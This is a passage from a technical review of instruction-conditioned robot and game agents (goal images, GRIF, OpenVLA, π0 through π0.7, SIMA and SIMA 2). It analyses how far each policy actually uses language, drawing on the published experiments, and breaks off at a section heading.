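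The results of Black and colleagues fit the same pattern. They used the same architecture for both policies, and each goal image was a photograph of the completed task. On the unfamiliar table, the policy given sentences often reached for the wrong object and never got the toothpaste or the crayon into the bowl. The policy given goal images succeeded 70% of the time with the toothpaste and 100% with the crayon. Both policies failed with the bell pepper because it was smooth, light and nearly as wide as the gripper, and specifying the goal more clearly does not improve a weak grasp.

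### What a goal image adds, and what it leaves out

A goal image shows where on the plate a carrot should lie, which way it should point and where the arm should finish, all of which the instruction "Put the carrot on the plate" leaves open. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) describes a goal image as an explicit geometric target that replaces an ambiguous instruction. Goal images also remove the need for vocabulary, because a policy that has never learned the word "crayon" can still compare the crayon's position in the camera image and the goal image.

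Ghosh and colleagues give two explanations for why Octo does better with goal images than with instructions. In their results, they suggest that goal images carry more information about how to achieve the task. In their discussion, they attribute the gap to the training data, only 56% of which has written instructions. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. If the software hid the sentence and the goal image equally often (the paper doesn't give the rate), sentences would have guided 28% of the training and goal images 72%. The comparison by Black and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem, because 60,000 recordings were available for goal images and 45,000 for sentences. A cleaner test would train both policies on only the recordings that have written instructions.

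Instructions can work as well as goal images even when language labels are scarce. They did for Lynch and Sermanet, whose single simulated room held so few objects that a small number of labels could cover every relevant name. Together, the results suggest that goal images have an advantage mostly because the robot doesn't have to work out what words refer to, and less because images give geometric detail.

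Goal images have their own weaknesses. *VLM-TDP* (2025) notes that they include backgrounds and objects irrelevant to the task. If someone moves the knife after the photograph is taken, matching the goal image would mean moving it back, even though the sentence mentions only the carrot. Some changes are also hard to see in an image. On "flip pot upright", Walke and colleagues' sentence policy succeeded in 40% of trials and their goal-image policy in 10%, and they point out that the pot's orientation is difficult to distinguish in a picture. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021), a system that learned a reward from sentences and planned its movements to maximise it beat goal-image matching by over 25% on six simulated tasks. That system did not learn by imitating an operator, so the result is weak evidence about policies like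 Octo, but it shows that images aren't always the better way to specify a task.

A goal image also requires somebody to complete the task first and photograph the result, unless software generates the picture. *MolmoB0T* (2026) tries a compromise in which the user writes a sentence and can also mark a point on the camera image to show which object is meant.

A policy built around written instructions may not work without them. *GIFT* (2026) improved CogACT, a vision-language-action model, by fine-tuning it with goal images as an extra input. When the developers kept the goal images but removed the written instructions, success fell to 0% on both grasping and stacking.

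### Training sentences to match goal images

A sentence could be made to work as a goal on purpose. Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, tried this with a method called GRIF. They matched each sentence to the change between a starting image and a goal image, because an instruction like "move the pan to the left" doesn't describe any single picture. One network, f, turns the sentence ℓ into a list of numbers. Another, h, turns the starting image and goal image into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when they belong to the same recording and dissimilar otherwise, by minimising

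−log [ exp(C⁺/τ) / (exp(C⁺/τ) + Σ exp(C⁻/τ)) ]

C⁺ is the similarity between a sentence and the change in its own recording, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each C⁻ is the sentence's similarity to the change in another recording, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ at 0.1 and three wrong changes, the loss is about 1.39 if all four similarities are equal. It falls to about 0.007 if the right change has a similarity of 0.8 and the others 0.2. A second term compares each change with its own sentence and with the sentences from other recordings in the same way.

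If every wrong change came from a different kitchen, the networks could succeed just by checking which objects were in view. Myers and colleagues therefore drew half of each batch from recordings stored next to each other, which usually share a scene. The networks then had to tell apart several tasks involving the same objects.

They next cloned a policy that takes these lists as its task input, using 7,000 labelled recordings and 47,000 unlabelled ones. On 15 instructions that were not in the training data, GRIF's average success was 81%. An adapted version of BC-Z, which aligns the two inputs in a simpler way, averaged 45%. Lynch and Sermanet's method, which trains one policy on both inputs without explicitly aligning them, averaged 30%, and cloning from the labelled recordings alone scored 0%. GRIF also benefited from starting with CLIP, a network pretrained on web images and captions,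 and performed much worse without it.

When Myers and colleagues trained GRIF without the unlabelled recordings, its average success rate on eight instructions in one scene fell from 74% to 48%. They saw that the robot mainly became clumsier at handling objects and still chose the right one almost as often. So the 7,000 labels were enough to teach much of what the sentences referred to, and the unlabelled recordings mainly taught movement. Octo's training has no term that aligns the representation of a sentence with that of its goal image, which may be another reason why Octo did worse with sentences than with goal images.

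GRIF comes closer than Octo to the goal account, since it represents an instruction by the outcome it describes. This makes it poorly suited to instructions about manner, such as Myers and colleagues' example "pour the water slowly", because the pictures before and after are the same at any speed. The researchers didn't test whether the arm would restore an outcome that someone had undone, so the policy may still have been performing a familiar movement towards a well-specified end.

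### OpenVLA and its tests

*OpenVLA* (2024) follows RT-2's recipe with parts that anyone can download. Two pretrained image networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, each encode the camera image as 256 patches. SigLIP's features are better for identifying objects, and DINOv2's are better for locating them. The model joins the two sets of features for each patch and converts them into the same format as the word tokens of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 then processes the image and instruction together and outputs seven action tokens. As in RT-2, each token stands for one of 256 steps across a range of movement, but OpenVLA's range excludes the most extreme 1% of movements at either end, so that a few outliers in the data don't make every step coarser.

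The team trained the model with 27 passes through 970,000 recordings. Unlike RT-2's developers, they used no web data at this stage. Open models have since become smaller. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most vision-language-action models now build on a vision-language model with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and many produce continuous movements by diffusion or flow matching.

OpenVLA's developers compared four models on 17 WidowX tasks, with ten trials of each task. The table groups the models' scores by what was new about each task. Partial success earned half credit on some tasks.

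| Score (%) | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New appearance or clutter | 8 | 29 | 52 | 87 |
| New positions | 25 | 8 | 55 | 60 |
| New sizes and shapes | 10 | 20 | 27 | 77 |
| New objects or instructions | 26 | 0 | 39 | 36 |
| Same scene, two instructions | 30 | 40 | 85 | 90 |
| All 170 trials | 19 | 20 | 51 | 71 |

Octo did far worse here than in its own developers' tests. One reason is that the arm usually had to travel to the object, whereas in the training recordings from this toy sink it always started directly above the object. When the testers started the arm above the eggplant, Octo put the eggplant in the pot five times out of ten, but only once from the tests' usual starting point. OpenVLA succeeded every time from both positions.

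OpenVLA's lead over RT-2-X is also partly due to cleaner training data. Every recording in one dataset began with an action of zero, and OpenVLA's team deleted these actions. RT-2-X was trained on the uncleaned data and tended to freeze, so the testers had to use its second most likely action throughout the tests.

### One scene, two instructions

The bottom category in that table shows most clearly how the words affect behaviour, because only the instruction specifies which object to move. In one test, OpenVLA's developers set out an eggplant and a red bottle and asked the robot to put one of them into the pot. They then returned both objects to the same starting positions and asked for the other. The second test used cheese and a red chili pepper, and the third used a blue cup and a pink cup. The robot earned half a point if it moved towards the right object but failed to finish the task.

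A policy that ignored the instruction would be right for at most one instruction in each pair, so it could score no more than 50%. OpenVLA scored 90% and RT-2-X scored 85%, so neither relied on the image alone in these scenes. Octo's 40% and RT-1-X's 30% could come from ignoring the instruction or from handling the objects clumsily.

The eggplant and red bottle tasks come close to a counterfactual test. Operators had put eggplants into pots in the same sink, but the recordings from it include no task with a red bottle. OpenVLA still scored 7.5 out of 10 on the two tasks combined and RT-2-X scored 8.5, so both must have reached for the bottle at least some of the time. But these models had learned from data that discourages guessing the task from the scene. Walke and colleagues had operators perform many different tasks in each scene so that a policy would have to attend to the instruction.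 Models fine-tuned on narrower data did much worse in later tests.

Two further experiments suggest where OpenVLA's ability to pick the right object came from. Among the pretrained vision-language models the team tried before settling on a design, LLaVA and IDEFICS-1 did equally well with a single object in view, but LLaVA scored 35 points higher when the robot had to pick the object named in the instruction from several. The team also trained a version of OpenVLA on BridgeData V2 alone. Its average over eight tasks dropped from 76% to 46%, yet it scored 8 out of 10 on the eggplant and bottle, against 7.5 for the full model. This result covers only one pair of objects, but it fits the pattern from RT-2, where the link between words and objects came mainly from web pretraining.

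Like RT-2's results, these support the prompt account for finding objects. They also fit the looser selector account, because the robot needs only one familiar movement, aimed at either the cheese or the chili pepper. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) says that language serves mainly as a "task identifier" in most such policies.

### When a policy without pretraining wins

OpenVLA's developers also compared it with Diffusion Policy, a method that generates actions much as Octo's head does but is trained from scratch. They gave each model the same 10 to 150 demonstrations per task on a new robot arm. Three tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, had a single fixed instruction. In the other three, the instruction named which of three objects to move, knock over or cover with a towel. The averages below are for those six tasks, first in familiar conditions and then with changes such as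 new objects or a new tablecloth.

| Score (%) | Diffusion Policy | Octo | OpenVLA without robot pretraining | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction, familiar | 97 | 27 | 55 | 73 |
| One instruction, changed | 50 | 7 | 20 | 60 |
| Several instructions, familiar | 25 | 72 | 42 | 67 |
| Several instructions, changed | 14 | 44 | 47 | 64 |

Diffusion Policy was the best of the four when there was one familiar instruction, with smoother and more precise movements, but the worst when there were several. In that case it scored lower than a policy that handled objects perfectly but ignored the instruction, which would be right about a third of the time. A few dozen demonstrations taught it a movement but apparently not which word went with which object.

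Octo had no pretrained vision-language model, yet it did slightly better than OpenVLA on several instructions in familiar conditions. Its language network had learned from text, but Octo had to learn the link between words and images from robot recordings. This seems to have been enough for choosing among three objects that appeared in the demonstrations, but less so once conditions changed. Robot pretraining also helped OpenVLA with several instructions, so its performance in this experiment didn't come entirely from the original vision-language model.

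More recent work suggests that Diffusion Policy's weakness was connecting the instruction to a place in the image. Tang, Shao and colleagues (*ResCue*, 2026) convert the instruction into a cue that marks the target's location and feed it to Diffusion Policy. This raised average success across 15 simulated tasks from 33.1% to 56.5%, compared with the 40.7% they measured for π0, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. One version of OpenVLA's successor, described in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), makes a similar change. It adds FiLM, the method from RT-1, so that the instruction adjusts the features inside both image networks before they reach the language model.

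## From π0 to π0.7: instructions as one part of a longer prompt

Octo and OpenVLA each take a single description of the task. The company Physical Intelligence began much as OpenVLA did, by adding robot training to a pretrained vision-language model. Its π0 model, from October 2024, took a short command. π0.7, from April 2026, takes the user's instruction along with a smaller immediate step, labels for speed and quality, and sometimes pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. It is the newest model on the company's list of releases, which runs to October 2026. These extra inputs make it harder to tell how much of the robot's behaviour is due to the user's instruction.

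### Turning noise into a movement

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built π0 from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on about 10,000 hours of their own recordings from seven robot set-ups, plus public recordings including Open X-Embodiment. The model outputs 50 actions at a time, which last one second at its top rate of 50 actions per second.

It produces each chunk by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method in Octo. In training, the software mixes a recorded chunk with random noise:

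A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here A is the chunk that the operator performed, ε is noise of the same size, and τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the operator's chunk). The network v receives this mixture along with the observation o and the instruction ℓ. It learns to output the direction that leads from the noise to the operator's chunk, by minimising

E‖v(A(τ), o, ℓ) − (A − ε)‖²

(The paper prints the target as ε − A, but its own procedure for generating actions only works with A − ε.) To act, the system draws fresh noise and follows the network's directions in ten steps, with δ = 0.1:

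A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o, ℓ)

Suppose a chunk were just one number, and the operator had moved the gripper 2 centimetres. If the noise is −1, the right direction is 2 − (−1) = 3. Ten steps of 0.3 then lead from −1 to 2.

Like RT-1's action tokens and Octo's diffusion head, flow matching lets a robot pass a can on the left or on the right without averaging the two routes. While the chunk is pure noise, the network's best prediction is still an average. But once the half-finished chunk leans slightly to the left, it is much more likely to have come from a recording that passed on the left, so the remaining steps complete that route.

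### How the words reach the arm

The tokens in a transformer exchange information through attention. Each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. It takes in a mixture of other tokens' values, weighted by how well its query matches their keys. In π0, PaliGemma's tokens represent the images and the sentence. The 50 actions have their own tokens, which pass through a separate, smaller set of weights called the action expert, with 300 million parameters. The action tokens can use the keys and values of PaliGemma's tokens.

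The action expert thus has access to the language model's internal states as well as its final output. For "put the knife on the plate", it can use the token for "knife", the image patches that show the knife, and whatever PaliGemma has computed about how they are related. RT-1, by contrast, works from a single summary of the sentence. π0's design is also fast, because PaliGemma runs only once per chunk and only the smaller action expert runs again for each of the ten steps.

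Access doesn't guarantee use, however, since a vision shortcut may fit the recordings just as well.

The action expert in π0.7 has 860 million parameters and still draws on all of the language model's internal states, but its training errors no longer change the language model. The language model learns about movement separately, by predicting actions as tokens, roughly as RT-2 does. Physical Intelligence introduced this training method in 2025 and describes it as a way to preserve what the language model learned from internet data.

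### Commands from a person and from another model

To find out whether π0 could use more detailed instructions, Black and colleagues fine-tuned it on clearing a table, setting a table and bagging groceries. They labelled the recordings in segments of about two seconds, each with the object to pick up or the place to put it. They then compared three ways of instructing the robot. In the first, it received only the overall command, such as "bag the groceries". In the second, an expert told it which object to pick up next and where to put it. In the third, a separate vision-language model looked at the scene and gave those step-by-step instructions.

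π0 did best with the human expert. The high-level model also helped, though less. The team put a smaller model through the bare-command and human-expert conditions as well. This model, π0-small, had 470 million parameters and had not started from a pretrained vision-language model. It followed commands less accurately, and the expert's guidance brought it no overall benefit.

The comparison between the bare command and the expert's commands is informative because the robot, network and task stay the same. Better words can only help a policy if the words affect its movements. The comparison between the two models is weaker evidence about pretraining because, as Black and colleagues acknowledge, π0 is also seven times larger. The fine-tuning recordings carried labels of the same kind as the expert's commands, so the experiment shows that π0 could use familiar instructions in a useful order,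 but doesn't test new instructions.

In *π0*, the high-level model was separate from the robot model. *π0.5* (2025) trained the robot model itself to predict the next subtask, and also trained it on web data, object detection and recordings from several kinds of robot. Given a request such as "clean the kitchen", the model could then produce an intermediate instruction such as "open the fridge door" before moving. RT-2's planning variant had done something similar on a small scale. With this broader training, π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its data. Outsiders who fine-tuned it on narrow sets of tasks later found that it often ignored changed instructions.

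Splitting tasks into smaller steps also had commercial uses. In a testimonial that Physical Intelligence published, a company that packs warehouse orders said that the intermediate model π0.6 followed prompts better, and that breaking tasks into subtasks let the robots handle more variations in customers' workflows.

### What π0.7's prompt contains

Behaviour cloning copies mistakes too, so developers usually filter out bad recordings. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues kept and labelled them. Their data includes clumsy demonstrations, failures, videos of people doing housework, and attempts by earlier models, including some trained with Recap, the company's reinforcement learning method. If an operator drops a carrot, the training example is labelled as containing a mistake. The network still learns to predict the drop, but it associates the drop with a label that nobody will use when they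 want the carrot on the plate.

The paper gives an example prompt for peeling vegetables, which contains these parts besides the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints:

| Part of the prompt | Example | What the robot receives in use |
|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | The user's overall request |
| Subtask | pick up the peeler | The next step, from a person or a high-level policy |
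| Speed | 8000 | A fast setting for the task |
| Quality | 5 | Always 5, the highest score |
| Mistake | false | Always false |
| Control mode | joint | Joint positions or gripper position, depending on the task |
| Subgoal images | pictures of the desired near future | Pictures from an image generator, or none |

"Speed" is the length of the whole recording in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500, so 8,000 steps would take 160 seconds on a robot that acts 50 times a second. When running the robot, Ai and colleagues set this value to the 15th percentile of recorded lengths for the task, so only 15% of recordings were quicker. People assigned the quality scores, from 1 to 5, and marked the segments with mistakes.

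These labels extend hindsight relabelling from what a recording achieved to how well it went. To measure their effect, the team sorted shirt and shorts folding data by quality and speed, then trained models with and without the labels on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and on all of it. The models with labels kept improving as the team added worse recordings, while those without could deteriorate. On laundry, espresso making and box building, removing the labels or the earlier models' attempts also lowered performance, especially the number of tasks the robot completed per hour.

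This result shows that "instruction" is a bit too narrow a word for what controls π0.7. Adding the label "quality: 5" to the instruction "fold the shirt" selects a better way of folding it. The labels work somewhat like asking a language model for expert writing. They also fit a selector account, in which the sentence and labels together pick out one region of a very large collection of recorded behaviour.

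### Why training hides parts of the prompt

During training, the software randomly removes parts of the prompt. It drops all the speed, quality and mistake labels from 15% of examples. In the rest, it drops each label separately 5% of the time, so each label appears in about 81% of all examples. The model learns to act with or without these labels, so a user can leave them out.

Subgoal images must be used more sparingly because they make the training problem too easy. Given the current scene and an image of it a moment later, the network only has to infer which movement connects them, which it can do without using the user's request. Ai and colleagues therefore include subgoal images in only a quarter of the examples. In 30% of those, they remove the written subtask so that an image can also stand in for it. The policy in *GIFT* failed completely without its written instruction, which shows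 what can happen when one input depends too heavily on another.

The other use of incomplete prompts is classifier-free guidance. This is a way to strengthen an input's influence by amplifying the difference between the outputs computed with it and without it. At each step that turns noise into actions, π0.7 can follow this direction:

∇ₐ log π(a | o, C) + β [∇ₐ log π(a | o, C) − ∇ₐ log π(a | o, C′)]

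C is the full prompt and C′ is the prompt with the chosen part removed. The gradient ∇ₐ log π is the direction in which a small change to the action would raise its probability fastest. The bracket is the difference the chosen part makes, and β sets how much of that difference to add. At β = 0, the robot follows the full prompt.

The effect is roughly to weight each action by

π(a | o, C) × [π(a | o, C) / π(a | o, C′)]^β

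Suppose the arm can reach quickly or slowly. The policy gives the quick reach a probability of 30% without a speed label and 60% with a label for high speed. With β at 1.7, one of the values that Ai and colleagues used, that probability rises to about 93%. Actions gain weight if the label makes them more likely, even if other actions were more common without it.

In principle, the same formula could amplify the effect of the user's sentence. Ai and colleagues applied it to the speed, quality and mistake labels to improve performance on dexterous tasks. The formula can only amplify a difference that already exists. If the policy ignores the word "knife", its output is the same with or without the word, so the bracket is zero and changing β has no effect.

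### Pictures of the next few seconds

A subgoal image is a picture of the desired near-future scene, given to the policy as an extra input. For "open the fridge door", it might show the gripper on the handle and the door ajar, details the instruction leaves out. π0.7 takes up to three of these images at once, including views from the robot's wrist cameras that show how the gripper should hold an object.

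Octo needed a person to supply a photograph of the finished task. π0.7 gets its pictures from a second network, which Ai and colleagues call a world model. They built it from BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter image generator and editor trained on web data. The world model takes the current camera images, the subtask and the quality labels, and generates an image of how the scene should look when the subtask is complete. Its training data includes robot recordings, videos of people and ordinary image-editing examples.

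One set of images takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four high-end graphics processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The system requests a new set whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds. Because each new image starts from the current view, an object that has slipped or rolled will appear in its new position in the next set. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on generated images as well as real future frames, so that it would cope with the generator's errors.

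The words now go both directly into π0.7 and into the image generator, which turns them into a picture for π0.7 to match. When a robot succeeds only with the pictures, the generator has connected the words to an outcome, and π0.7 has supplied the movements.

### Unfamiliar rooms, odd descriptions and reversed tasks

Ai and colleagues first tested a broad range of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. They used 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in a row, for tasks such as tidying objects, using furniture or wiping up a spill. π0.7 carried out a much larger share of the instructions correctly than π0.5 and π0.6. The rooms were messy and allowed many different tasks, so a policy that guessed the task from the scene would often have been wrong. However, an instruction with new wording may still call for a familiar movement.

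A second test, on an office desk, compared ordinary requests with unusual ones. All three models did well on ordinary requests such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did better than its predecessors on unusual ones, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" or a request for an object one would use to eat soup, and it did better still with subgoal images. Each request called for an ordinary grasp, and the difficulty was in identifying the object. Like RT-2's results with symbols and sums, this supports the prompt account.

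The third test used counterfactual instructions. In the company's recordings of clearing tables, rubbish always went in the trash and dishes in a bin for dirty dishes. For "Reverse Bussing", the team asked the robot to put the dishes in the trash and the rubbish in the dish bin. π0.5 and π0.6 did poorly, and π0.7 did much better.

The test used 12 objects: seven dishes and utensils, and five pieces of rubbish. A robot that sorted them in the usual way would score zero, but one that dropped everything in the trash would score 7 out of 12. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that the robot was sorting by instruction, but a middling score isn't.

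A robot that only selects learned behaviours could also succeed at this task, if the behaviours it chose from were small enough. Picking up a plate and dropping something in the trash were both familiar. Even the unusual pairing may have had precedents elsewhere in the data, since the example labels in the paper's overview of its training data include "throw away the silver spoon". The reversed task still required the robot to follow the words instead of doing what it usually did in that scene, so it couldn't have succeeded by inferring the task from vision alone.

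The other reversed task was harder. The company had recorded robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but not the reverse. When π0.7 was asked to move a plate from the microwave to the fridge, generated subgoal images were critical to its success. Ai and colleagues attribute this to the image generator's training on web data, which allowed it to produce an image of the right outcome from the text.

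Here the plate's starting point and destination had both changed, and the robot had to open and close two doors in an unfamiliar order. A picture of the plate in the fridge removes much of the ambiguity about what to do next. Partial scores are again hard to interpret, because a robot could earn four of the six points by opening and closing the doors, without ever touching the plate. π0.7 was evidently capable of the necessary movements, since it could perform the task with pictures, but it didn't reliably produce them from words alone.

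### Loading an air fryer

In the best-documented attempt to get π0.7 to do a new task, the robot received only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of loading an air fryer. The company's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish.

The team then tried language coaching, leading a policy through an unfamiliar task with one short instruction after another. A person told the robot to grasp the air fryer's handle with the left hand, open it, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in, and close the air fryer. π0.7 did much better with this coaching, and better still when it also had subgoal images. π0.5 and π0.6 performed very poorly with the same kind of coaching, so dividing the task into steps wasn't enough. The policy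 also had to connect "handle" and "open" to an appliance it had hardly encountered.

One general command was enough for a task that appears in the recordings, such as replacing a trash bag, where π0.7 had examples of the whole sequence. With the air fryer, it seems to have had most of the movements but no reliable way to put them in order.

Physical Intelligence also searched at length for where the robot had learned about air fryers. It found two recordings of a robot closing one in a home, with labels about pushing in the frying basket and moving the basket to the left side of the counter. It also found recordings of a different kind of robot arm in DROID, a public dataset. All of these looked quite different from what the robot did in the experiment. The company thinks the rest of what the robot knew came from web pretraining and other robot tasks.

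Five instructions from a person are a lot of help, so the team next replaced the person with a model. They saved the instructions from several coaching sessions, along with what the robot had observed at the time. On these records they fine-tuned a copy of π0.7 to produce the next instruction from the camera images, the overall task and the instructions so far. This high-level policy then guided the original model through the task. Ai and colleagues found that it roughly matched live coaching on five tasks, including loading the air fryer, toasting a bagel and the reversed microwave task.

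No operator had ever steered the robot through these tasks, so the new training contained words and images but no demonstrated movements. This is strong evidence that what the robot had lacked was the order of the steps. It is weaker evidence of a general ability to plan, because the high-level policy had learned from coaching on the same tasks, for which a person had already worked out what to do.

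Wording also seems to matter. Air fryer success reportedly rose from 5% to 95% after the team reworded its instructions, but this result appears in neither the paper nor the announcement. Without the two wordings and the number of attempts, it is impossible to tell whether the new version only used more familiar phrases or also broke the task into better steps. A gain from familiar phrases alone would suggest that the policy is sensitive to phrasing in a way that an agent pursuing a goal shouldn't be, whereas giving the robot better steps would be much the same as coaching it.

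### How new the tasks were

π0.7 also managed some short tasks without coaching. It pressed down the plunger of a coffee press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped headphones with a cloth and spun a desk fan, although the company had not deliberately collected data for any of these. Sentences worked about as well as generated images. To see what this ability depended on, Ai and colleagues retrained the model without the 20% of robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks. It did considerably worse on new tasks than a model that had lost a random 20%. RT-1's developers had found the same on a smaller scale when they removed the rarer instructions.

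A shirt-folding test gives better evidence that the movements themselves could change. All the laundry recordings came from other robots, mostly small ones with two light arms, but the team ran the test on two much larger, heavier industrial arms. Operators of the small robot often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, while π0.7 gripped it vertically on the large robot, which suited those arms better. With subgoal images, π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten highly experienced operators who had also never folded a shirt with the large arms. π0.7 could not have been replaying a recorded path, although it may have combined folding learned on one robot with grasps learned on the other.

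Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish that a task is new, because their dataset is so large that a related skill may appear under another label or in the middle of some other task. They accept that the model may mostly be "remixing" behaviours, and argue that this is what generalising by combination amounts to. Whether the model is remixing hardly matters to someone who wants the sweet potato cooked, but it matters a good deal for choosing between the accounts, because a system that recombines short stretches of behaviour under verbal direction could pass all of these tests without representing the final outcome.

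The company tested π0.7 itself, mainly against its own earlier models. π0.7 also differs from π0.5 in its data, its memory of recent images and its architecture, so its better scores on instructions can't all be credited to the longer prompt. The team kept earlier models' attempts at the generalisation tests out of the training data, which removes one obvious source of inflated results. Success rates were typically 60–80% on unseen tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, compared with over 90% on many trained tasks.

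Ai and colleagues hope that people will eventually prompt and coach robots instead of collecting new recordings of movements, but outside users still rely on such recordings. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets other companies use its latest models (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers collect demonstrations on their own robots, fine-tune a model and use its failures to decide what to record next. One of them, Almond, spent four days on this process to get a robot to smooth the edges of spacers for its own assembly.

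## SIMA and SIMA 2: following instructions in video games

Robot trials are slow, partly because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. In a video game, researchers can reload a saved position, and one landscape may allow dozens of tasks. Google DeepMind has built two agents that follow written instructions in such games. SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), from March 2024, learned by copying human players. SIMA 2, from November 2025, is a version of Google's language model Gemini trained first by copying players and then by reinforcement learning.

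Both agents use the same interface as a human player, receiving the images on the screen and outputting key presses and mouse movements. They have no access to the game's internal record of where things are, and the game doesn't wait while they compute their next action. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, called playing in real time from images alone "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

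### How SIMA learned

Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, trained SIMA by behaviour cloning on recordings from commercial games and from simpler 3D worlds built for research. The games included No Man's Sky, a planet-exploration game; Valheim, a Viking survival game; and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player controls a destructive goat. Most instructions were for tasks a player can do in about ten seconds, such as "turn left", "collect carbon" or "get raspberries".

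SIMA processes screen images with two pretrained networks, one trained to match details of pictures with text and the other to predict what happens next in a video. Transformers combine their output with the instruction and a memory of earlier moments, and SIMA produces eight actions at a time. It also learned to predict whether the task was complete. During play, it uses classifier-free guidance to amplify the effect of the instruction. π0.7 applies the same method to its speed and quality labels.

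SIMA had no pretrained language model. It learned language from the players' annotations and was limited to their vocabulary, so there is little basis for the prompt account here. Anything it gained from web data had to come through its image networks.

### The same agent trained without language

An agent can sometimes guess its task from the scene, regardless of the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, and can guess that it should cut the carrot. They therefore chose starting positions that allowed many tasks, and ideally tested several instructions from the same position. In the research worlds, many tasks included decoy objects, and the agent failed at once if it touched one. Where software couldn't check the result, experienced players judged videos of the attempts. They marked an attempt as a failure if the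 agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

To measure how much guessing could still achieve, the team trained another agent on the same kind of recordings but without instructions. This agent learned what players usually do in a given scene. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) gives its average score as just above 30, on a scale where 100 is the score of an agent trained on a single game. SIMA scored about 165. The announcement calls the behaviour of the agent without instructions "appropriate but aimless". For example, it might gather resources, which players often do, when the task was to walk somewhere.

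On a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time, the agent without language 11%, and experienced players 60%. The players' score is low partly because the judges were strict, failing one player who was told to recharge the mining beam but opened the starship menu first.

The agent without language chooses what to do almost entirely from what it sees, so its score estimates how many of the tests an agent can pass without using the instructions. Because SIMA scored about five times as high on average, most of its success must have depended on the words. The same method gave a very different result for some of the LIBERO robot tasks, where a small policy did nearly as well after it was retrained without language.

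However, the comparison can't show how SIMA used the instructions. An agent with a stored routine for each of several hundred sentences would also beat one that receives no sentences, so the result is compatible with both the selector account and the goal account. The result is also an average over many tasks, so SIMA may still have ignored the instruction in scenes where players nearly always did the same thing.

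### Single-game specialists and unseen games

The agents that scored 100 on that scale were specialists, each trained only on recordings from the game it was tested in. SIMA, trained on recordings from all the games, beat the specialist in each of the seven environments with numerical tests, by 67% on average. Training on one game evidently helped in others. But the specialists weren't very good players, so an agent can score 165 relative to them and still have a modest success rate, as SIMA did in No Man's Sky.

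Abi Raad and colleagues also trained versions of SIMA with one environment left out and tested each version on the environment it had missed. These versions averaged about 90, close to the specialists. They did better than the specialists on skills that many games share, such as going down a hill, but worse on actions particular to one game. Some transfer relied on shared conventions, since the left mouse button grabs or uses an object in most games.

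One flaw in this test is that the image networks had sometimes trained on pictures from the game that was left out. Goat Simulator 3 avoids this problem because no part of the system had seen it, and the agent that hadn't trained on it still did about as well as the specialist. These results show that SIMA's learned behaviours work in unfamiliar surroundings, but an agent that selects among learned behaviours could also do this if those behaviours use visual feedback.

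### Gemini with a keyboard and mouse

In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Gemini, to write its actions as text in a fixed format. Ordinary software converts this text into presses of any of 96 keys, mouse clicks and small mouse movements. RT-2 controlled a robot arm in much the same way. SIMA 2 can also write a reply to the user or a line of reasoning before it acts. Its input includes recent frames and earlier instructions, replies and reasoning.

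SIMA 2's developers, like RT-2's, kept some of the model's original training data in the mixture. They call the remaining losses in general ability minor. After all its training, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science questions.

### Descriptions written after play and instructions given before it

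People made most of the gameplay recordings and supplied the accompanying words in two ways. In one, a person played freely and later described what they had been doing. In the other, called Setter-Solver, a "Setter" watched the game and gave live instructions to a "Solver", who played. SIMA's developers had also used both methods.

Suppose a player runs away from a boar and ends up beside a birch tree. Watching the recording later, the player might label it "go to the birch tree". The label is accurate, and hindsight relabelling would produce the same one, but the player's goal was to escape the boar. Behaviour cloning would teach the agent that going to a birch tree involves sprinting and swerving. If a Setter had said "go to the birch tree" beforehand, the Solver would have looked for the tree, walked to it and stopped.

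Only the live instruction reflects what the player was trying to do, because it came before the actions and prompted them. The later descriptions are "not causally tied to the player's intent", as Bolton and colleagues write. The difference probably matters most when the target is out of sight. A Solver told to find a campfire has to look around for it, whereas a free player who happens to find one provides no example of searching. The paper doesn't compare agents trained on each kind of label alone, so how much live instructions help is unknown.

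SIMA 2's reasoning has a similar history. People don't write down their thoughts as they play, so the team had a larger Gemini model add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of successful recordings afterwards. The added text had to fit what was on the screen and what the player did next, but it didn't cause the player's actions. When SIMA 2 plays, the reasoning comes before the action and can influence it. Even so, sensible reasoning is weak evidence that the agent acted for the reasons it gave.

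### Reward for tasks that software can check

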